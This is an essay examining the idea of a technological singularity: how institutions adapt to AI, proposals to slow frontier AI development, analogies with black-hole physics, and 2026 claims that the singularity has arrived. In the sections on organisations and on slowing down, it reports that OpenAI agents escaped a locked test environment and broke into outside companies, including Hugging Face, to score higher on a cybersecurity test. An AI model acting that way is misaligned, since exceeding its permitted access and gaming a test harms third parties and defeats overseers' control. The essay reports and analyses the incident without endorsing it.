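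These institutions changed their rules within about one yearly cycle, much faster than a legislature could. It is harder to know whether they have preserved good judgement. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26 per cent of the papers in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2021, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. So peer review was unreliable to begin with, and growth alone did not make it noticeably worse. Repeating the experiment now would only partly test the effect of AI, because two committees that rely on the same model might agree more often without judging any better. A fair test would also need to check whether reviewers catch errors planted in the papers.

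### Organisations as a brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will mostly slow AI down. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides a technology's path into three stages. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with legal research. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion is usually the slowest stage because organisations have to change how they work, and sometimes the law has to change too.

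The electrification of factories is their main precedent. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. Replacing the steam engine with one large motor brought little benefit. The gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

The US Census Bureau's figures on AI are broadly consistent with this. The share of firms that reported using AI in some part of their business rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. If it kept growing by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, so the pace may well pick up. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size. The result also depends on the wording of the question, and an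 earlier version that asked only about producing goods or services gave about 10 per cent.

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. Narayanan cites an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. Workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and the researchers thought this might raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Their estimate assumes that people get 25 per cent more done in the hours when they use AI. A year later, the same survey series found that about 55 per cent of working-age adults used it and that the share of working hours had risen to nearly 6 per cent. People evidently try AI quickly but use it for a small part of their work, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

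*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they infer too much from slow beginnings, because AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first and still not follow the course of earlier technologies. The strongest evidence comes from the companies that build AI, which do not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. So AI can spread slowly across the economy but very fast within the few organisations that determine how quickly it improves.

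Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society could control the effects even if AI began to improve itself. An incident in July 2026 counts against this. As Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not deployed the agents, so rules about deployment would not have prevented the damage.

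Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most workplaces. The constraint they describe is weaker where individuals can use AI without permission, as the conference reviewers did, and it hardly affects development inside the AI companies.

### Slowing down on purpose

Some of the people developing AI now want to be able to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

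The companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down together, but a company gains by racing ahead if its rivals slow down, and loses by slowing down alone if they do not. A promise to slow down solves this only if others can check that it is kept and breaking it carries a penalty.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and called for a slowdown in the improvement of AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did so because AI had begun to help build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what poorly controlled agents could do. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democratic countries coordinate,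 and eventually seeking an agreement with authoritarian states. He wanted government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace development, but governments did not. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some American state legislators wanted to act, and they described the summer's incidents as a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly.

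On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also set out what he wants from American law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees to safety and related work, and that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

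A six-week delay reduces a year's progress only modestly. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, losing 6 weeks out of 52 would still leave the year's total progress at about 1.8 times the earlier level. Amodei considers the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can therefore hurt Anthropic's competitive position while making little difference to the overall speed of AI development.

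Amodei's proposed speed limit could matter more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a strict singularity. But there could still be up to 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. If each generation doubled ability, it would grow in a year by a factor of about 67 million with the 14-day wait, 64 with 60 days and 16 with 90. These are upper limits, because development takes time beyond the wait, but they show how much the length of the wait matters. The rule would also not cover improvements that don't need a new frontier model, such as better software around an existing one.

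Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. In October, it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These facts make the delay look less like a sacrifice. They do not show that Anthropic invented it, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with the access that Amodei proposes could check the dates.

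Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest measuring how AI companies divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, which is harder to relabel. Companies would disclose the figures, and an independent auditor would check them. They roughly estimate that capping the share for capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting system.

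Their colleague Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two away from being able to align superintelligent AI with confidence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

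The disagreement is partly about how much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. On this view, a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, so the United States could do more on its own than people often assume. Such a lead might cover much of the time Amodei wants if he is right that a year or two would help greatly, but if Lifland is right, it would run out years too early without an agreement with China.

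## Where the comparison with physics holds and where it fails

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, makes the comparison in *The Technological Singularity* (2015). In physics, he writes, a singularity is a place or moment at which the mathematics fails and people can no longer understand what happens. A singularity in history would occur if exponential technological growth changed life so drastically that human affairs as we understand them today came to an end. The economy, the government, the law and the state would not survive in their present form, and even values such as the sanctity of life would be superseded. Penguin Random House, which sells the book, says Shanahan aims to examine scenarios, not to predict. The sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes the passage at length in *Accelerating into the singularity*, though his own instinct is to see the idea as a form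 of "techno-religion".

Shanahan's version is the broadest form of the practice reading, and it is slightly wrong about physics. The mathematics of a gravitational singularity works well enough for Penrose to have proved theorems with it, but the theory stops describing the world there. "Present form" is also a weak test for institutions. Britain extended the vote from a few per cent of its people before 1832 to almost all adults by 1928, which changed the form of the state, but government kept working throughout. For the comparison to be very informative, an institution has to become unable to do its job.

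| Question | Singularity in general relativity | Practice reading |
|---|---|---|
| What fails? | The theory's account of paths that end | Particular rules, skills and institutions |
| Does anything become infinite? | Often the curvature, but the definition does not require it | No |
| Does the failure have a definite place or time? | No place in spacetime, but a falling observer has a finite time left | A different and often blurred date for each practice |
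| Do all observers agree on it? | They agree that paths end, but may feel different forces | Often not |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Not from inside a non-rotating black hole | Sometimes |
| What do experts do next? | Most look for a better theory, and some accept the singularity | Repair, replace or abandon the practice, or slow the change |

### When a framework runs out of answers

The two cases are most alike in that a framework people relied on stops giving usable answers, and this can happen before anything becomes infinite. *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities* (Crowther and De Haro, 2021) explains how this happens in general relativity by treating Einstein's theory as an approximation to some deeper theory with a very short characteristic length ℓ. The deeper theory would add corrections to Einstein's equations, and these grow with the curvature. If a is the distance over which spacetime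 curves noticeably, the first correction is roughly (ℓ/a)² times the size of Einstein's term.

When a is a thousand times ℓ, the correction is about one part in a million, and physicists can ignore it. When a shrinks to ℓ, the correction is as large as the term it corrects, and Einstein's theory is no longer reliable. The curvature there is enormous but finite. If ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a black hole of one solar mass reaches this stage at r ≈ 10⁻²² metres, just outside the singularity at r = 0. A practice also works only within a certain range. In the earlier model of learning, it fails when conditions last no longer than people need to learn the rule, and both times are finite.

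In a Substack essay, Blake Elias objects that the point at which Vinge says old models must be discarded is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. People discard models for many reasons, he points out, such as finding a simpler explanation or seeing the old model make a grossly wrong prediction. A mathematical singularity is a much stronger condition, since the function has no well-defined value there.

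One reply is that physicists also use "singularity" to mark the limit of a model. Crowther (2025), in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, describes this as the dominant attitude. According to SciTechDaily's *Are We Wrong About Black Holes?* (2025), many physicists see the word mainly as an admission that they don't yet understand the core of a black hole.

Physicists use "singularity" for only some of the limits of a theory. Newton's theory of gravity gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds a century, but nobody calls that a singularity, because the theory still gives a definite answer. General relativity implies that some paths end and doesn't determine what follows. Most outdated practices fail the way Newton's theory does. A worker can still use a pension plan based on old life expectancy figures to work out how much to save, but the amount will be too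 small. The Crow warrior's coup-stick is closer to a true singularity, because after the battles ended nothing he did could count as keeping his vow or breaking it. Elias is therefore right about most of what people call a breakdown, and "singularity" fits only the rarer cases in which a rule can no longer be applied.

### No equation for human affairs

Penrose could derive from a short list of assumptions that light rays fail to continue, and anyone who doubts the result can check the steps. There are no agreed equations from which to derive a similar failure of courts, markets or families. Physicists have an excellent theory but have never observed a singularity, whereas people who study societies can watch practices fail but have no theory for predicting which will fail next, or when.

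Practices also fail separately and to different degrees, although Shanahan lists the economy, the law and the state together. In May 2010, the American stock market malfunctioned for some minutes while the courts and the post kept working. Elias similarly objects to the idea of a singularity because he sees several rapid but continuous transitions, such as growing inequality and a rising risk of war, and no single event at which humans lose control.

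This looks like a sharp contrast with the single point at the centre of a black hole, but Hamilton and McMaken (2026), in *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point*, argue that the point is a misconception. Suppose two people fall straight into a non-rotating black hole at the same time, from directions separated by an angle φ. The last that either ever sees of the other is at a radius of

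r = r_s sin²(φ/2),

where r_s is the radius of the horizon. If they fall from opposite sides, φ is 180 degrees and each loses sight of the other at the horizon. At 90 degrees it happens halfway in, and at 10 degrees at less than 1 per cent of the horizon's radius. The distance between them shrinks towards zero, but no signal can pass between them any more, so they never meet. Hamilton and McMaken conclude that they arrive at different parts of a surface. They expect the same of real, rotating black holes, where small disturbances should make a singular surface form at an inner horizon.

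The argument distinguishes places on the singularity by which events can influence them, but physicists have no agreed way of attaching such places to spacetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts that put the Big Bang arbitrarily close to every event in the universe. The formula for the falling travellers losing sight of one another does not depend on that dispute. So even in physics, "the singularity" need not be one event that happens to everybody, which weakens Elias's complaint. But there is still a large difference, because failing practices can affect each other and the travellers no longer can. For example, companies could not follow a law because the European standards bodies missed a deadline.

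### Who decides that something has failed

Physicists can agree on whether a model of spacetime contains a path that ends, but they disagree more about what the ending means to a traveller. The philosopher Erik Curiel has suggested that physicists can tolerate infinite curvature, because the force a traveller feels can depend on how she moves. Crowther and De Haro reply that in some cases the forces grow without limit however she moves, and that these cases are a problem for the theory whether or not anyone is torn apart.

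Disagreement about practices is deeper, because people want different things from them. If machine translation improves quickly, a translator may see her profession collapse while her former clients see translation working better than ever. In the current argument about AI, people may also mean different things by "singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects statements from Altman and Elon Musk that the singularity has arrived, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that humanity is in its "foothills", and from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that such talk is "made up". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the word. He has a point, because without a definition, more data on AI would not settle who is right.

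People also respond to what they expect, which a black hole's geometry does not. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) observed that the mere prospect of a singularity was already changing behaviour. People spoke of the near future in months instead of years, and treated haste as a virtue. Brand offered no measurements, but the mechanism is familiar from bank runs. If enough students decide that no skill will keep its value, they stop training, and a profession can run short of people before any machine can replace them. People's responses can also prevent what they expect. Brand assumed that humanity would somehow avoid the singularity, partly because people would warn of it early and build in correctives. If a warning prevents the disaster it forecasts, the absence of a disaster does not show that the warning was mistaken.

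The same responsiveness makes some failures reversible, whereas nobody inside a non-rotating black hole can turn back from the singularity. Most share prices recovered within half an hour after the 2010 flash crash, and the Crow took up the Sun Dance again after more than sixty years, though in another form.

Experts have more freedom in choosing what to do next than the word "breakdown" suggests. Crowther and De Haro find four attitudes among physicists:

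- remove the singularity by improving the existing kind of theory;
- remove it with a quantum theory of gravity;
- keep it, because there is a reason to want it;
- treat it as unimportant.

Each response to a singularity in physics has a counterpart in human affairs. A conference repairs its existing review system when it requires authors to review papers, and starts to build a different one when it gives part of the reviewing to machines. A legislature may keep slow procedures that it knows will fail in some emergencies, because it fears hasty laws more. Other failures bother few people, such as the decline of letter-writing. The comparison fails in that physicists can work on the problem for a century without harming anyone, and they know that any new theory must agree with Einstein's wherever the curvature is small. People have to keep using a court or a school while they rebuild it, and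 they may not agree on what the new one should preserve.

### A horizon is a different thing

Writers still confuse the singularity, where spacetime breaks down, with the event horizon around it. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from autumn 2026, says that nobody can observe anything past the point where spacetime breaks down, then asks whether humanity is reaching "that point of no return". The limit on observation and the point of no return both describe the horizon, where spacetime has not broken down. The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* took Altman's 2025 remark about the horizon as an announcement that the singularity was here. Fortune (2025) correctly placed the horizon before the singularity, accepting that Altman might be right about the first while leaving open what the second would be like.

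In August 2026, Bostrom used the horizon comparison more carefully. He told Business Insider, according to The Week, that it may be impossible to know exactly when humanity has crossed into the singularity. He compared this to someone falling into a black hole, who crosses the horizon and is then cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, though to that person "everything still seems the same as before". A textbook on LibreTexts confirms this account of the physics.

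His comparison supports the idea of a point of no return but counts against calling that point a breakdown. General relativity works as well at the horizon of a large black hole as it does on Earth. Similarly, if a society crossed such a horizon, its courts and schools would keep working as usual. Under the practice reading, however, the people who use those institutions should be among the first to notice that something was wrong.

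Suppose, as an invented example, that airlines stop teaching pilots to land without automatic systems. On the day the last course closes, every aircraft lands as safely as before. Thirty years later, the last people with the skill have retired, and an airline that wants to go back has nobody to teach it. Passengers would experience a breakdown only if the automatic systems then failed. Even this is a weaker barrier than a real horizon, since engineers and pilots could rediscover the skill with some effort. The flash crash was the reverse case, because the market broke down but soon recovered.

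Marcus denies that people have crossed a horizon when he says they can still shut AI off if they want to. His remark doesn't settle whether AI is making some practices unworkable. Showing that a society has passed a point of no return requires showing that it can no longer turn back, and the fact that life seems normal at the time is not evidence either way.

The event horizon is also a poor image for the limits of prediction. A physicist outside cannot see past it, but she can calculate what happens to a traveller who crosses it. A Cauchy horizon is the boundary beyond which the starting conditions no longer determine what happens. In an idealised rotating black hole, it lies well inside the event horizon. A non-rotating black hole has no Cauchy horizon, so general relativity fixes the traveller's future up to its end. Vinge's wall across the future resembles a Cauchy horizon more than it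 resembles a singularity or an event horizon, the two usual comparisons.

### Brand's stretched society

Brand's best-known image compares people in an accelerating future to a traveller falling toward a black hole, whom gravity stretches into a long thin shape. He wrote that the future pulls at people while parts of them resist, and that society could be "dismembered". Some groups would follow each new technology over the horizon and out of sight, while others would lag behind, still feeling the pull but unable to see its source.

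The stretching is the most useful part of the comparison. It comes from an uneven pull, and a strong pull that was equal everywhere would not cause it. Rosa's desynchronisation is the social counterpart. The physics adds a condition that Brand did not mention, which is that a falling body feels strain only because it holds together. Two loose pebbles would simply drift apart. Fast and slow groups should therefore strain society most where they have to coordinate, as a court and the companies it regulates do, and as a software firm and a monastery hardly do.

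The part about the horizon fits less well. Light can cross a horizon inwards but not outwards, so leaders who had crossed it could still see the people behind them but would be invisible to them. Technology companies, by contrast, mostly try hard to sell what they have made to everybody else. Brand meant that only people near the leading edge would understand the world. They might struggle to explain it, but others can still learn from them through teaching and imitation. The stretching does not require a horizon or a singularity either. It begins well outside a small black hole, and a society changing at a steady speed could suffer from it if some groups were always faster than others. Brand's hope of dodging the singularity makes sense only if the warning comes before society reaches the horizon.

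### What other words would commit a speaker to

Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in electronic form, asked readers of his blog to suggest a replacement for the term "singularity". In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), he argued that the term is wrong for people who know its mathematical meaning and meaningless to those who don't. History has no undefined point. He wrote that early humans without language could not have understood poetry however long anyone explained it, but that nobody can name the second when a language capable of Shakespeare arose. One commenter, Brian Atkins, defended the word for the case in which a self-improving machine transforms everything within a few days, so that people could later identify the exact hours when it happened. Even a change that fast would have a beginning and an end, and every quantity would stay finite throughout.

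Four years later, in *Better word than "singularity"* (2008), Templeton proposed "the Takeoff". People already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs, the everyday meaning would not mislead anyone, and the image of accelerating suddenly off the ground was close to what he wanted. He conceded that it might be too mild. Someone who uses the word claims that some ability or output is rising, and can fairly be asked how fast, but makes no claim about institutions. An ordinary takeoff is planned and does not change the passengers' habits. The word therefore suits the growth reading and an intelligence explosion much better than the practice reading, since AI could take off inside a few companies while most workplaces changed slowly.

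Templeton had also considered a "blind corner", a turn that nobody can see around before reaching it. This is a modest claim about foresight and, as he noted, it leaves out acceleration. Maxwell's sensitive points, where a tiny cause can decide a large outcome, also leave out acceleration. They suit a single close vote or a misread radar warning, and anyone who uses the idea has to say which small act could make the difference.

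"Tipping point", which another reader suggested, implies a testable claim about feedback. Suppose 100 people stop following a rule, and each person who stops leads 0.9 others to stop, on average. The total then levels off at 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000. If each leads 1.1 others to stop, the number grows until few people still follow the rule. A small change in influence therefore decides whether the practice survives. The term suits practices that depend on other people's compliance, such as honest reviewing, and it can apply even if change in general isn't accelerating. It would be misleading for a skill that goes out of date, because one carpenter's outdated software does not make another's obsolete.

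The reader Brian Hurt preferred the term "technological phase change". Ice follows predictable rules until it melts, and then the rules for water apply. Some of the ice can melt while the rest stays frozen, just as some practices can fail while others continue. Hurt thought that nobody could work out the new rules from the old ones. That is true of someone who knows only how ice behaves, but the laws governing the molecules stay the same, and physicists can use them to calculate a good deal about both phases. Human needs and reaction times might likewise stay the same in a changed society and help people predict how it would work.

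In statistical physics, a phase transition such as melting is also a singularity, because a formula for an ideal, infinitely large sample stops being smooth at that point. In a real block of ice, the change is only very steep. If the technological singularity is read as a change in human practices, a phase transition is a better model than the centre of a black hole, since it allows old and new rules to exist side by side and needs no infinite quantity. But the comparison implies a new phase with stable rules of its own, as water has. It would fail if conditions went on changing faster than people could learn, because society would have no new set of rules to settle into.

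## The singularity as a forecast

People also use the word "singularity" to make forecasts. A useful forecast describes an event clearly enough that people can later agree whether it happened. It comes with a date or a probability, and the forecaster can name an observation that would count against it.

The growth reading can meet these conditions. A hyperbola fitted to a named measure gives a date, and growth that falls below the curve counts against the forecast. Population growth fell below von Foerster's curve long before its date passed in November. The prediction reading meets the conditions less well, because someone who says that nobody can foresee events after a certain date cannot say what to look for on that date, unless the claim is about how accurate forecasters are. The practice reading names an event, the end of human affairs as people know them, but Ulam gave no date and did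 not say which affairs he meant, so somebody could have announced it in 1914, 1945 or 2020 and nobody could have proved them wrong.

### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Both forecasts appear in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*.

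The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. This forecast is hard to judge because people can have the means to build something long before anyone builds it. The window from 2005 to 2030 is easier to judge and has four years left.

Vinge wrote "surprised" without giving a probability. Suppose he had given the event a 90 per cent chance of falling within his 26-year window, spread evenly, and a 5 per cent chance of coming later. If it has not happened by the end of 2026, the last four years of the window account for about 14 of the original percentage points, and all later dates for 5. Someone with no other evidence should then put the chance of the event coming after the window at about 27 per cent, up from 5. Progress in AI since 1993 may justify a lower figure, but without a starting probability nobody can say how much more or less likely Vinge's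 forecast has become.

According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by about 2029 and people to merge with them by about 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he based the 2045 date on a calculation about hardware. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on it, each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Anyone will be able to check the computing power in 2045, but a billion times as much calculation may not mean a billion times as much intelligence. The calculation also doesn't address what would happen to courts, schools or jobs.

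Kurzweil made a more precise prediction in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each of three judges is to interview the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, and the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The bet is a proper forecast because it specifies an event and a deadline and can be proved wrong, but it is much narrower than the singularity. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* notes that researchers have claimed for years that AI passes such tests, and cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that they measure human gullibility. Kurzweil could win the bet without settling whether machines have reached the human level.

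### Nine events with one name

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2013). Fisher and Severini describe these meanings as overlapping.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next |
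| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds beyond the human level appear |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection makes society unstable until a crisis changes how it works |
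| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and starts to slow down |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

These events could happen decades apart, or some could happen without the others. If the growth of technology began to slow in 2030, the slowdown would count as the singularity in the sense of an inflexion point but would refute a forecast of infinite progress by mid-century. Sandberg thought few people, if any, considered infinite progress plausible. The practice reading comes closest to his phase transition and complexity disaster, which are also the hardest to assign a date.

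### Claims of arrival

The statements that AI leaders made in 2026 show what happens when people announce an event without defining it.

Demis Hassabis closed the opening show of Google's developer conference in May by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* dates the speech to Tuesday 19 May, while Shivam dates it to the 20th. As evidence, Hassabis said that AI agents and automated coding were starting to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. He also said that the singularity "means the era that we're in". His claim cannot be false under that definition, but the definition fits badly with the word "foothills", which suggests that the singularity is still ahead.

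Hassabis was more precise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that he did not expect AGI to arrive on a single day but proposed an "Einstein test" for it. Researchers would limit a model's knowledge to what people knew in 1901 and see whether it could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, such as special relativity. A model could clearly fail this test, but researchers would have to make sure that its training data contained no later physics.

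Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. According to Live Science, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside companies and solved open mathematical problems. Some reports say he was agreeing with Altman, but Altman's remark came out three days later, on the podcast *Relentless*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we're actually in the moment" that he and his colleagues used to talk about over lunch without being very serious. ABC News takes this to mean that AI can now improve itself, but Altman does not say so in the quoted remark. He had been more careful in his June 2025 essay, where he wrote of a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code without help.

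Musk made the claim again on 22 November, writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming people to the singularity. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked out the proof with Claude, the company's AI. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk's post named no model and gave no specific evidence.

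Reports differ on how secure the proof is. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote on 23 November that nobody had checked it. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) reports in much more detail that Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. It adds that on 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library said they were fully confident in the proof, after running it through several independent checkers. Tesla Mag is probably right about the machine checks, and Giella may have meant that no mathematician had yet read the argument, which is about 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to have read.

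Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, drew a forecast from the proof. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his argument that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis is intelligent enough to automate AI research, so self-improvement must be close. The inference from mathematics to research is weak. Lean can check immediately whether a step in a proof is valid, whereas an AI researcher has to choose which experiments are worth running and wait for the results. Shivam describes a safety research problem on which Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two people working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said its models were still much weaker at choosing their own goals.

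### Disputes about facts and about words

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus mainly criticized the lack of a definition, then tested the claim against several. People had not merged with machines, as in Kurzweil's version, and they could still switch AI off. He didn't think the future had become impossible to foresee. For Good's version, he used a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two. He wrote this in the summer, before the Riemann proof, which may or may not count because a mathematician guided the work. Marcus expects no singularity this decade.

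The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face because engineers had not isolated the test properly, and that nothing in the records pointed to superintelligence. He accepted that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI, so on that point he disagrees with Altman only about whether to call it a singularity. Crowcroft said it was not a new kind of change, because people have used tools to make better tools since the flint age.

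The Week reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative. According to Shivam, however, Huang had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two statements are consistent if AGI is an ability that a machine can have and the singularity is a claim about what follows, but they show that agreeing about AGI does little to settle the question of the singularity.

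In November the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collects replies from readers, who objected that the teenager has had 17 years of other training and that driverless cars already carry passengers. Musk and LeCun disagree about whether a superintelligence has to be good at everything or only far better than people at something very hard, since LeCun did not deny that the proof was impressive and Musk would hardly deny that robots are clumsy.

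Agreeing on a definition of the singularity makes it easier to settle whether it has begun, but people can still disagree. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the investor Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman both take self-improvement as the test. Sidley thinks AI has passed it because Claude will write most of the next Claude, with people overseeing only peripheral parts of the work. Rosman thinks it has not. They could resolve this by checking which work Claude and people each do inside Anthropic, whereas Musk and LeCun could not settle their disagreement that way.

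### Why the steep part always seems near

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the singularity is an illusion that exponential curves produce. If a quantity doubles every ten years, then at any point the next ten years will add as much as the whole of the past. A curve drawn up to 1950 and one drawn up to 2026 look the same when scaled to fit the page. Both are flat for most of their length and nearly vertical at the end. Seth makes the same point in Live Science, and concludes that the feeling of standing at a critical moment is very poor evidence of actually being at one.

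This objection is sound against anyone who reads a date off an exponential curve, because such a curve has no special point of its own. It does not apply to a hyperbola, whose doublings come faster and faster, so that a person's place on the curve matters. Nor does it apply to the practice reading, because people need a certain time to learn a rule, and that time stays the same however the graph is scaled. In the earlier model, exponential change was therefore enough to make a practice fail at a definite time.

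### Whether the belief rests on faith

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity because all are weighty, unseen and distant in time. They found neither a convincing argument from reason nor enough evidence for the singularity, and concluded that people who believe in it do so on faith, though they did not claim that it would never happen. Kurzweil has done little to discourage the comparison with religion, answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

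The philosopher David Chalmers had already offered an argument from reason in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It runs as follows:

1. There will be AI at the human level, before long.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He based the second on the idea that people will build AI by a method they can keep improving, unlike ordinary reproduction. The third repeats Good's reasoning, with the condition that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence.

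People can attack each premise without mentioning faith, as Thorstad's work on diminishing returns does with the third, so Chalmers partly answers the charge. He gave good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but his argument is very loose as a forecast and gives almost no reason to expect a singularity in a particular decade. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades. He also qualified every step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater could be a disaster or a decision to stop. If no superintelligence exists in 2200, he could say that the time had not run out or that something had intervened.

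### Views of history

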